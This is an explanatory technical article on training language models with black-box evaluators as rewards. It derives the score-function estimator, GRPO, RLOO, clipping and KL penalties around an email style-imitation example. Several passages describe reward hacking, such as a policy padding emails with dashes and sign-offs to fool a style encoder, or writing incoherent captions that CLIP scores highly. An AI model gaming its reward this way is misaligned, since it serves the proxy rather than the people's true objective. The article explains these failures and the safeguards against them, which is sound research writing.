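# Black-box evaluators as reward functions in reinforcement learning

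## What a black-box evaluator is and where it sits in training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something outside the model gives it a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a language model, the scorer can be almost any program. The "environment" in reinforcement learning is whatever the model interacts with, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) defines a language model's environment as any external evaluator, most often a second model that imitates human ratings.

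An evaluator here takes a text and returns a score. It is a black box when training uses only that score and not the evaluator's gradients, the derivatives that show how the score responds to small changes in the input. The term describes how training uses the evaluator, so even a model whose parameters are all public can be a black box.

### Once round the loop

For example, a model might rewrite users' email drafts in one particular person's style. Each rewrite should match that style, sound natural, and keep the draft's meaning.

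The loop begins with a prompt, here the draft. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes at each position a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the probability of a whole text, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

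Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text of $T$ tokens, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over all the texts it could write, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. The policy produces a rewrite by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities, so the same draft can yield different rewrites.

Next come the evaluators. For style, the usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a model computes from a text in such a way that similar texts receive vectors pointing in similar directions. A style encoder is an embedding model for which "similar" means similar in style. Cosine similarity then measures how far two vectors $u$ and $v$ agree in direction:

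$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) measures personal style as the cosine similarity between embeddings from LUAR, a style encoder. It also reports scores from Pangram, a detector that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) evaluates imitations of everyday writers with authorship models, a measure of stylistic distance and another detector, GPTZero. Both papers use these tools to assess finished texts. In the email case, the same kinds of tools provide the training signal. A style encoder compares the rewrite with the person's earlier emails, an AI-text detector serves as a proxy for naturalness, and a content embedding model compares the rewrite with the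 draft.

Suppose the policy samples four rewrites of one draft, and the first scores 0.70 for style, 0.40 for naturalness and 0.76 for meaning. Averaging these scores gives it a reward of 0.62. If the other three receive rewards of 0.48, 0.55 and 0.35, the group mean is 0.50. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, subtracts this mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.10. This gives the four rewrites advantages of roughly 1.2, −0.2, 0.5 and −1.5. The update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest (*SpecRL*, 2026), so the first and third rewrites become somewhat more likely for this draft and the second and fourth less likely. The loop then repeats with another draft.

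The evaluators contribute only their scores to the update. *REAL* (2026) formalizes this by treating the reward as a scalar weight on the policy's own gradient, and its derivation assumes that the reward does not itself depend on the policy's parameters. In the email case, the score of 0.62 does not indicate which phrase produced it.

This training starts from a pretrained model that can already write. Fine-tuning means training such a model further for a narrower purpose, and it does not have to involve an evaluator. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce reference texts. *Small Is Enough* (2026) uses this method for a task very close to the email case. Helper models rework paragraphs from a user's own documents, and a small set of added parameters, one set per user, learns to turn each reworked paragraph back into the original. The method needs pairs of texts, which the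 helper models make easy to produce. Reinforcement learning needs no reference rewrite because it reinforces whatever scores well, including texts that no training set contains, but it therefore depends entirely on the scores.

### What the reward stands for

The designer of the email model wants recipients to take the rewrite for the person's own writing and to understand it as they would have understood the draft. This is the true objective, but no program measures it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes the same problem in standard practice, where developers cannot directly access the true reward, so they train a proxy on human preferences or pick a publicly available one, and then maximise that proxy.

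Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises a proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective. For example, if the person being imitated often uses dashes and signs off with "Cheers", a style encoder might give a higher score to an email with a dash in every sentence and three sign-offs. No recipient would believe the person wrote it, but the update would still make such emails more likely. If training continues long enough, it can reach overoptimization, where the reward still rises while the true objective falls.

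One common restraint is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution $P$ differs from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when $P$ gives high probability to texts that are rare under $Q$. With this KL penalty, training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence between policy and reference. Lambert explains that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one leaves it more freedom to increase reward. An email with three sign-offs is improbable under the reference model, so a policy that favours such emails receives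 a larger penalty.

### Why the evaluator's gradient is missing

Neural networks usually learn by differentiation. The chain rule carries the derivative of a final score back through every computation to each parameter, and training then adjusts each parameter in the direction that improves the score. For the email model, this would mean differentiating from the style score back through the encoder and the text to the policy, which would give a pathwise gradient, but this chain of derivatives can break in several places.

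The gradient is first interrupted where the model samples text. A tiny change in the parameters might raise the probability of opening an email with "Hi" from 0.400 to 0.401, but the sampled email either opens with "Hi" or doesn't, so the encoder has no slightly different word to read. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways around this for diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The first gives the evaluator an average of all the candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. This average is differentiable, but the evaluator learned only from real tokens, so its score becomes unreliable when the average is far from any of them. The second gives the evaluator the sampled token but computes the gradient as if the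 input had been the average, so the score and the gradient belong to different inputs. Both errors grow as the model becomes less certain which token to choose. The paper's method blends the two inputs at each position according to that uncertainty, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Even these workarounds assume that the policy and evaluator split text into the same tokens, and often they do not. LLaDA-8B, one of the policies in those experiments, shares only 45% of its vocabulary with one reward model and 55% with another. Tokens missing from the evaluator's vocabulary received no gradient, which reduced the gains from using gradients. A plain score avoids this problem because the evaluator can receive the finished text and apply its own tokenizer. Per-token scores can also work when the tokens differ. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026)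 takes a log-probability for every token from a second language model and maps these values onto the policy's tokens by matching character positions. When one of the second model's tokens spans several of the policy's, each gets a fraction of its value, so the total stays the same.

Some evaluators run on another company's servers. A commercial AI-text detector, for example, takes in an email and returns a score without sharing its parameters, so every score requires a call to the detector. *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Personalized Text Generation* (2023), an earlier application of reinforcement learning to texts including personal emails, reports that training its prompt rewriter took thousands of calls to an external interface.

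Rules have no useful derivative, even when all their code can be inspected. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses a rule to score answers to mathematics problems. A text pattern extracts the final answer, and the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. An email system might check that every date and amount in the draft reappears in the rewrite. Such a function is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few points, so its derivative is zero or undefined. Compilers and program verifiers, which *SpecRL* names as typical sources of reward, return the same kind of result.

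Trainers therefore have to treat rules and remote services as black boxes. A style encoder with public parameters, however, is a neural network, so a trainer can differentiate its score with respect to its input embeddings. Only the sampling step and perhaps the tokens keep that gradient from reaching the policy. Even so, trainers often don't use it. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) passes sampled and reference texts through a feature network, computes rewards from the resulting vectors, and updates the policy from the rewards alone.

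Treating the evaluator as a black box gives up gradients that could help training. In experiments by Tejaswi and colleagues, a method that used reward gradients to help generate training texts reached up to 70% more reward than a scalar-only method after the same number of steps. It was faster in clock time in only one of four settings, because differentiating through the evaluator takes extra computation. The same reward model guided generation and measured the gain, so the 70% figure doesn't show whether the texts were better.

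### From REINFORCE to present practice

Learning from a single number is older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks whose units produce random outputs. The environment evaluates the network's output and sends one number to all the units, and each unit adjusts its own weights using that number and the probabilities of its own output. Williams named this family of rules REINFORCE and proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it points exactly along the gradient when every weight has the same learning rate. The theorem requires the learner's probabilities to be differentiable but not the process that computes the reward, and every method that trains a language model with a black-box evaluator relies on this difference.

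*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) used black-box evaluators to train a small recurrent network to convert sentences between informal and formal style, and reviews between negative and positive. Earlier systems without paired examples could use only training losses that were differentiable in the model's parameters. This one scored its outputs with three separate modules, which correspond closely to the three scores in the email case. A classifier estimated whether a sentence was in the target style, word mover's distance served as a proxy for whether its meaning was preserved, and a language model rated its fluency. Word mover's distance measures how far the words of one sentence must travel in embedding space to become those of another. The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 that the researchers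 chose by rule of thumb.

The modules could score only complete sentences. To reward individual words, the system completed each partial sentence several times by sampling, averaged the scores, and rewarded each word by how much it changed that average. When the style classifier was trained only in advance, a generator that maximised its score still did not produce sentences in the target style. The researchers therefore kept training the classifier during the run, using the generator's own sentences as counterexamples.

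The system beat two earlier methods on a combined score for content and style in all four directions. The human evidence is more limited because annotators judged only 100 sentences per task, all from this system. In the informal-to-formal task, they judged the output more formal than the original in 83% of cases. An automatic classifier labeled only 60% of such outputs as formal, though deciding whether a sentence is formal is harder than deciding which of two is more formal.

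*Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "black-box model" for an evaluator that is a differentiable network. Its system, ESPER, learns to caption images without training on matched image-caption pairs. The evaluator is CLIP, which maps images and texts into one embedding space. ESPER keeps the language model GPT-2 frozen and trains a small network that converts an image into ten vectors that form part of GPT-2's prompt. GPT-2 samples a caption, and the reward is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption, rescaled by fixed constants. Because CLIP gives no feedback on individual tokens, Yu and colleagues saw no direct way to differentiate its score with respect to the caption. They also note that sending no gradients into CLIP's text network keeps training fast and memory use low. They expected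 reward hacking, with incoherent captions that CLIP would rate highly, so they added a KL penalty, a reward for plausible text and a penalty for repetition.

On a standard captioning test, ESPER scored 78.2 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, against 63.6 for the best earlier method without paired data. Much of that score depended on first training GPT-2 on captions as plain text, separately from the CLIP reward. Without that step, ESPER reached only 29.1. For sound recordings, the researchers replaced CLIP with an audio counterpart and kept the rest of the training setup. This swap is easy because the method relies on the scores an evaluator returns.

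Current practice keeps the same loop but changes most of its parts. The policy is now a large pretrained model, and one score normally covers the whole response, without the word-by-word completions used in 2019. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, whereas ESPER trained a second network to predict the reward. Lambert traces how reward models trained on human comparisons spread from video games in 2017 to language models in 2019 and then to ChatGPT, and how rewards from checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, were added later. General language models also serve as evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* asks one or more of them questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and builds the reward from the probability that each gives to "YES".

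The closest present-day example to the email case is a model trained to imitate novelists. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) first trained an embedding model to assess whether two passages share an author, and scaled its similarity scores to run from 0 to 1. They then used these scores as the main reward for a story-writing model with 8 billion parameters, with smaller rewards for content and for finishing the story. The trained model's average style score across Twain, Austen, Dickens and Hardy was 0.893, higher than the openly available models in the comparison. Because the same embedding model produced both the reward and the style score, this result shows only that training raised the reward. Testing whether the stories sound like Twain to a reader would require human judges or an evaluator that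 wasn't used in training.

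## How scores become a parameter update

Since the evaluator supplies only a number, the direction of each update has to come from the policy's own probabilities.

### The score-function estimator

Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average score over every text the policy could write, with each text weighted by its probability. For a prompt $x$ and a reward $r$, this is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

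The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ collects the derivatives of $J$ with respect to all the parameters. Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y} r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Changing $\theta$ changes how often the policy writes a particular email, but not the score the style encoder returns for it. The score is therefore a constant factor, and only the policy's probability needs a derivative. A pathwise gradient would instead need the derivative of the reward function $r$.

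Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible text. An average over sampled texts would be practical, but for that each term needs a factor of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of sampling $y$. The rule for differentiating a logarithm supplies it:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Multiplying both sides by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and substituting the result into the gradient gives

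$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The gradient of the expected reward is thus the expectation of the reward times the gradient of the output's log-probability. To estimate it, the trainer samples $N$ texts, scores them, and averages:

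$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE. "Score function" is the statistical term for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ and is unrelated to the evaluator's score.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) lists the conditions under which the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average. One condition is that a small change in the parameters must not make a possible output impossible. The paper shows that the estimator fails for a uniform distribution between 0 and $\theta$, where changing $\theta$ changes which values are possible. The true gradient of the mean is 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2 on average. Language models avoid this problem because their final step, the softmax function, gives every token a probability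 above zero.

### One score for all the tokens

The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the reward multiplies every term:

$$r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a rewrite starts with "Hi", which the policy gave a probability of 0.4, and the whole rewrite receives a reward of 0.62. Each token has a raw value called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of the log-probability of "Hi" is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 with respect to its own logit, and minus the other token's probability with respect to any other token's logit. Before the learning rate scales it, the update therefore raises the logit of "Hi" by 0.6 × 0.62, or about 0.37, and lowers the other logits by the same total amount. The calculation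 is the same at every position and uses the same reward of 0.62.

A clumsy clause in the middle of a good rewrite thus gets as much credit as the sign-off that raised the style encoder's score. Training can distinguish the two only over many samples. If the sign-off appears mostly in high-scoring rewrites and the clumsy clause appears equally often in good and bad ones, the updates to the clause's probability tend to cancel, provided that some of them are negative.

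Some algorithms try to assign credit to individual tokens. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called the value network or critic, to predict the final reward from each position in the text. Lambert explains that each token can then receive its own advantage, whereas methods without a critic give every token in a text the same one.

### Baselines

If every score lies between 0 and 1, the plain estimator pushes up the probability of every text it samples, even the worst. The average over many samples is still correct because better texts get a stronger push, but the update from a small batch can point in the wrong direction.

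Single-sample gradient estimates can be noisy even for a policy with one parameter. Suppose the policy produces rewrite A or rewrite B with equal probability, and the parameter is the logit of A. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6, the true gradient of the expected score is 0.05. Multiplying each score by its derivative gives a single-sample estimate of 0.40 for A and −0.30 for B. These average to 0.05, but both are far from it and the second has the wrong sign. Subtracting the mean score of 0.7 before multiplying makes both estimates exactly 0.05, since 0.1 × 0.5 and −0.1 × −0.5 are equal.

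The subtracted number is the baseline, $b$. It does not bias the estimate, because the term it adds has an expectation of zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_{y} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the derivative of their sum is zero. The proof requires the baseline $b$ to be independent of the sampled text, though it may differ from prompt to prompt. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) takes the policy's expected reward on the prompt as the ideal baseline, which has to be estimated during training.

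PPO's critic provides such an estimate but is typically as large as the policy. For language models, it may not be worth training. *Back to Basics* (2024) compared PPO with plain REINFORCE, which treats the whole text as a single action, and found that REINFORCE's win rate was 3.2% to 20.3% higher across all its combinations of dataset and model.

The cheaper alternative is to sample a group of $G$ texts for one prompt and compare their rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other texts in the group as the baseline for each text:

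$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Since $r_i$ does not enter its own baseline, the estimate stays exactly unbiased. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to avoid training a critic, standardizes the rewards as in the earlier email example, with $\sigma$ as the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

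Some implementations divide by $G-1$ inside the square root, which changes all the advantages by the same factor. Dr.GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and omits the standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{Dr.GRPO}} = r_i - \bar r$$

Multiplying the Dr.GRPO advantage by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the RLOO advantage, so the two methods push the parameters in the same direction and differ only in step size. Including $r_i$ in the Dr.GRPO baseline is therefore harmless, even though it seems to break the rule in the proof. GRPO differs more, because its divisor changes from prompt to prompt.

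### What the standard deviation does to noise

The table gives the advantages for two groups of four rewrites.

| Scores | RLOO | Dr.GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.40, −0.13, 0.13, 0.40 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | −0.020, −0.007, 0.007, 0.020 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The scores in the second group are twenty times closer together, and Dr.GRPO's advantages shrink by the same factor, but GRPO's do not change. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two texts per group, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores.

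This is useful if the small differences are real. But a style encoder's score may move by 0.01 because of a changed line break. The ranking in the second group is then arbitrary, and GRPO trains on it as strongly as it would on a real one. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* works out an extreme case in which seven of eight outputs get identical scores and the eighth scores slightly higher. The eighth output receives an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, the same as if it had been the only correct answer.

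A single faulty score also affects the rest of its group. Suppose the evaluator returns 8.0 instead of 0.8 for the best rewrite in the first group. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) derives an upper limit of $\sqrt{G-1}$ on any advantage in a group of $G$, so this rewrite's advantage rises only to 1.73. But the other three advantages become −0.64, −0.58 and −0.52. They are now almost equal, so the update barely reflects which of those rewrites was better, and the third, which was above average, is pushed downwards.

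*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of noise by training with and without dividing by the standard deviation. When the evaluator was a reward model trained on human comparisons, which gives finely graded but noisy scores, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the outputs. When the reward was a reliable 0 or 1 for a mathematics answer, removing it made little difference. This is partly because, in a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation of 0–1 scores can vary only by a factor of about 1.5, so dividing by it can't magnify very much. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a theoretical lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. Between the two groups in the table, that variance falls by a factor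 of 400.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes the division as a way to even out the advantages across prompts, which lowers gradient variance and steadies training. The division also gives more weight to hard prompts. For 0–1 rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of GRPO's update is proportional to $\sigma$, and without the division it is proportional to $\sigma^2$. A prompt that the policy solves once in eight attempts therefore gets 66% of the weight of one it solves half the time under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO. Lambert sees this lower weight as a possible drawback of dropping the division, since a rare success on a hard problem may be a valuable signal.

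*GDPO* (2026) provides the clearest experimental evidence for keeping some normalization. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, GRPO raised format correctness from 4.74% to 76.33%. When GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, format correctness was 0%, although average accuracy was almost the same (29.26%, compared with 30.18% for standard GRPO). The paper's own method normalizes each reward separately before adding them.

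*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found the opposite in agents that carry out long tasks and rarely succeed. For these agents, dividing by the standard deviation was enough to turn harmless training into catastrophic training. The agents also received a small auxiliary reward for predicting what would happen next. When every attempt in a group failed the task, all the variation in reward came from these predictions, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled it up to full size. An email system with one coarse score and one minor, finely graded score could have the same problem.

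A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation across a whole batch of prompts. Prompts whose scores barely differ then get small advantages, and the overall step size stays stable. Xu and Ding combine this with a running estimate of each prompt's expected reward, so they need only one sample per prompt. Their method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points across five mathematics benchmarks. It also changed how often each prompt came up in training, so the gain can't be attributed to batch normalization alone.

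When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero under each of these formulas, so the policy can't learn from that group. As one workaround, Xu and Ding describe sampling until the scores differ, which requires more generation and more calls to the evaluator.

### Clipping

Generating and scoring texts is slow, so trainers often take several gradient steps on the same batch; Lambert puts the usual number at one to four. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the texts. To correct for this, training weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

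$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1})}$$

Maximising $\rho_{i,t} A_i$ without any limit can change the policy far too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) therefore introduced clipping, which GRPO also uses. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

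where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the token "Hi", which had a probability of 0.40 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the updates can raise the probability until it passes 0.48. Beyond that point the expression is flat, its gradient is zero, and the token stops pushing. If the advantage is negative, the pushing stops below 0.32.

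The probability of "Hi" can still move outside those limits despite clipping, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. If those updates lower the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 0.30, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the token's gradient still raises its probability, with no reduction from clipping. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the gradient is exactly the score-function estimator.

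Because the limit applies to a ratio, the probability of a rare token can change only a little. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Lambert warns that clipping can therefore keep a policy from learning rare but important tokens. A later variant, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, computes one ratio for the whole text, to match the single score the text receives.

### The KL penalty

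Clipping compares the policy with its recent past, and the KL penalty compares it with the reference model. There are two places to put the penalty. *Aligning to What?* (2025) subtracts it from the reward before computing the advantages:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own texts is the KL divergence. If the policy is twenty times as likely as the reference model to write an email with three sign-offs, the log-ratio is about 3. With $\beta = 0.05$, a score of 0.80 then becomes a reward of 0.65.

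The estimator remains correct even though this reward depends on $\theta$ and the derivation kept the reward outside the derivative. Differentiating the log-ratio adds one more term, $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias.

GRPO usually puts the penalty in the objective instead, next to the clipped term. In the version that *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses, training maximises

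$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i} T_i} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon) A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in text $i$. The fraction in front matters more than it might seem. The original GRPO divides each text's sum by that text's own length. A bad answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the downward push per token that an equally bad answer of 100 tokens gets. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers longer and longer, and Dr.GRPO removes this length divisor along with the standard deviation.

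According to Lambert, many trainers who use checkable rewards now leave out the KL penalty. There is more reason to keep it when the reward comes from a style encoder or detector, because it helps prevent the model from exploiting the evaluator's flaws.

### Accurate evaluators can be slow teachers

Every advantage comes from differences between scores, so it matters how far apart an evaluator scores the texts that the policy writes. Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs of texts that they rank correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so an evaluator that gives four rewrites 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

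*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* studies how reward variance affects training. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over texts that the current policy generates for one prompt. When it is low, the gradient of the expected reward is small, and the paper proves that the gradient cannot grow quickly during training. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to improvement in the true objective as well as in the reward used in training.

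The experiments required a known true objective, so the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. They relabeled preference data with ArmoRM and trained five new reward models on the relabeled data. The share of training prompts that came with the policy's own texts ranged from all to none across the five models. A sixth evaluator was a copy of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but reduced the distances between scores. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale, then used RLOO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, three times with each evaluator.

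The flattened copy had perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.111. The five new models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own texts correctly, with variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Training with the flattened copy raised the true objective significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. Over the first couple of passes through the data, even training with the original ArmoRM, which had a variance of 0.256, raised it more slowly than training with one of its imperfect imitations.

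Across the evaluators, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in the true objective after one pass. Accuracy on the policy's own texts had a correlation of −0.28, and the average of variance and accuracy had one of 0.94. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were few evaluators and one was built to be accurate but have low reward variance. In another experiment, with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward but not in the true objective, because it was inaccurate. Accuracy also mattered more in longer training, since the true objective levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

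The same evaluator can train one policy well and another poorly, because reward variance depends on the texts that the policy writes. A style encoder that easily distinguishes clumsy imitations from decent ones may give nearly equal scores to everything a more skilled policy produces. GRPO's division by the standard deviation corrects this completely if the scores are just a scaled-down version of well-spaced ones, as in the table. But if the remaining differences are mostly noise, the division amplifies that noise.

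### Outputs that the policy never samples

The estimator sums over sampled texts, so the evaluator's score for a text affects the update only if the policy samples that text. An unsampled text's probability can still change, because lowering the probability of sampled texts frees probability for the others and because different texts share parameters. If the policy uses a person's characteristic opening in one rewrite out of 1,000, a group of eight rewrites has a 0.8% chance of containing it.

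Training might seem safe if the starting model already writes the best response fairly often. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that it is not always so. They measure a policy's coverage by the number of samples it needs, on average, to produce an optimal response:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $Y^*_x$ is the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt $x$, and a smaller $C_\pi$ means better coverage. During training, responses are sampled from the current policy, so its coverage matters, and that coverage can get worse while the reward improves.

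An update can raise the expected reward while making the best output less likely. Suppose a policy writes the best email, with a reward of 1, with probability 1/6, a decent email, with a reward of 0.9, with probability 1/2, and thousands of emails that earn 0 with the remaining probability of 1/3. The expected reward is 0.617. Each email's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The best email has the larger advantage, but the decent email is three times as likely, so with a learning rate of 1, the decent email's logit rises by 0.142 and the best email's by only 0.064. After one step, the expected reward has risen to about 0.640, but the probability of the best email has fallen from 0.167 to 0.163.

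Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which this decline is severe, and call it coverage collapse. The starting model needs at most six samples on average to find an optimal response. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward, REINFORCE must pass through a phase in which finding an optimal response takes a number of samples exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the number of training steps is exponential too. Reducing $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 100 multiplies the exponent by about ten. The collapse occurs even with exact gradients, so drawing more samples to estimate the gradient would not prevent it. Sampling a handful of responses from the starting model and keeping the best would solve the same problem.

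A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't help. A strong penalty keeps the policy too close to its starting point to become nearly optimal, and one weak enough to allow that starts to pull the policy back only after coverage has collapsed. The paper's remedy is to repeatedly replace the reference model with the latest policy, so that the penalty can be strong at every stage while the policy still moves a long way in total. On the constructed problem, the number of steps then grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$.

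The theorem proves the collapse only for a worst case with a single prompt and a separate parameter for every response, and the guarantee for the remedy assumes a simplified policy that learns only a linear layer on top of fixed features. Huang and colleagues expect the collapse to occur in real language models too, but the theorem does not establish how often. Resetting the reference also removes the fixed anchor to the original model, which matters when the evaluator is unreliable.

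## What scoring without gradients permits and what it costs

The score-function estimator works with any evaluator that returns a number, but it does not use information about how that number would change if the output changed slightly. A pathwise gradient uses this information but places more requirements on both the evaluator and the policy.

### Two estimates of one gradient

For a pathwise gradient, the output must be a smooth function of the policy's parameters and a separate source of randomness. A normal distribution has this property. If $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution, then $x = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ is a sample with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the evaluator's score $f(x)$ is differentiable too, the chain rule gives

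$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f(x)\, \nabla_\theta x\big]$$

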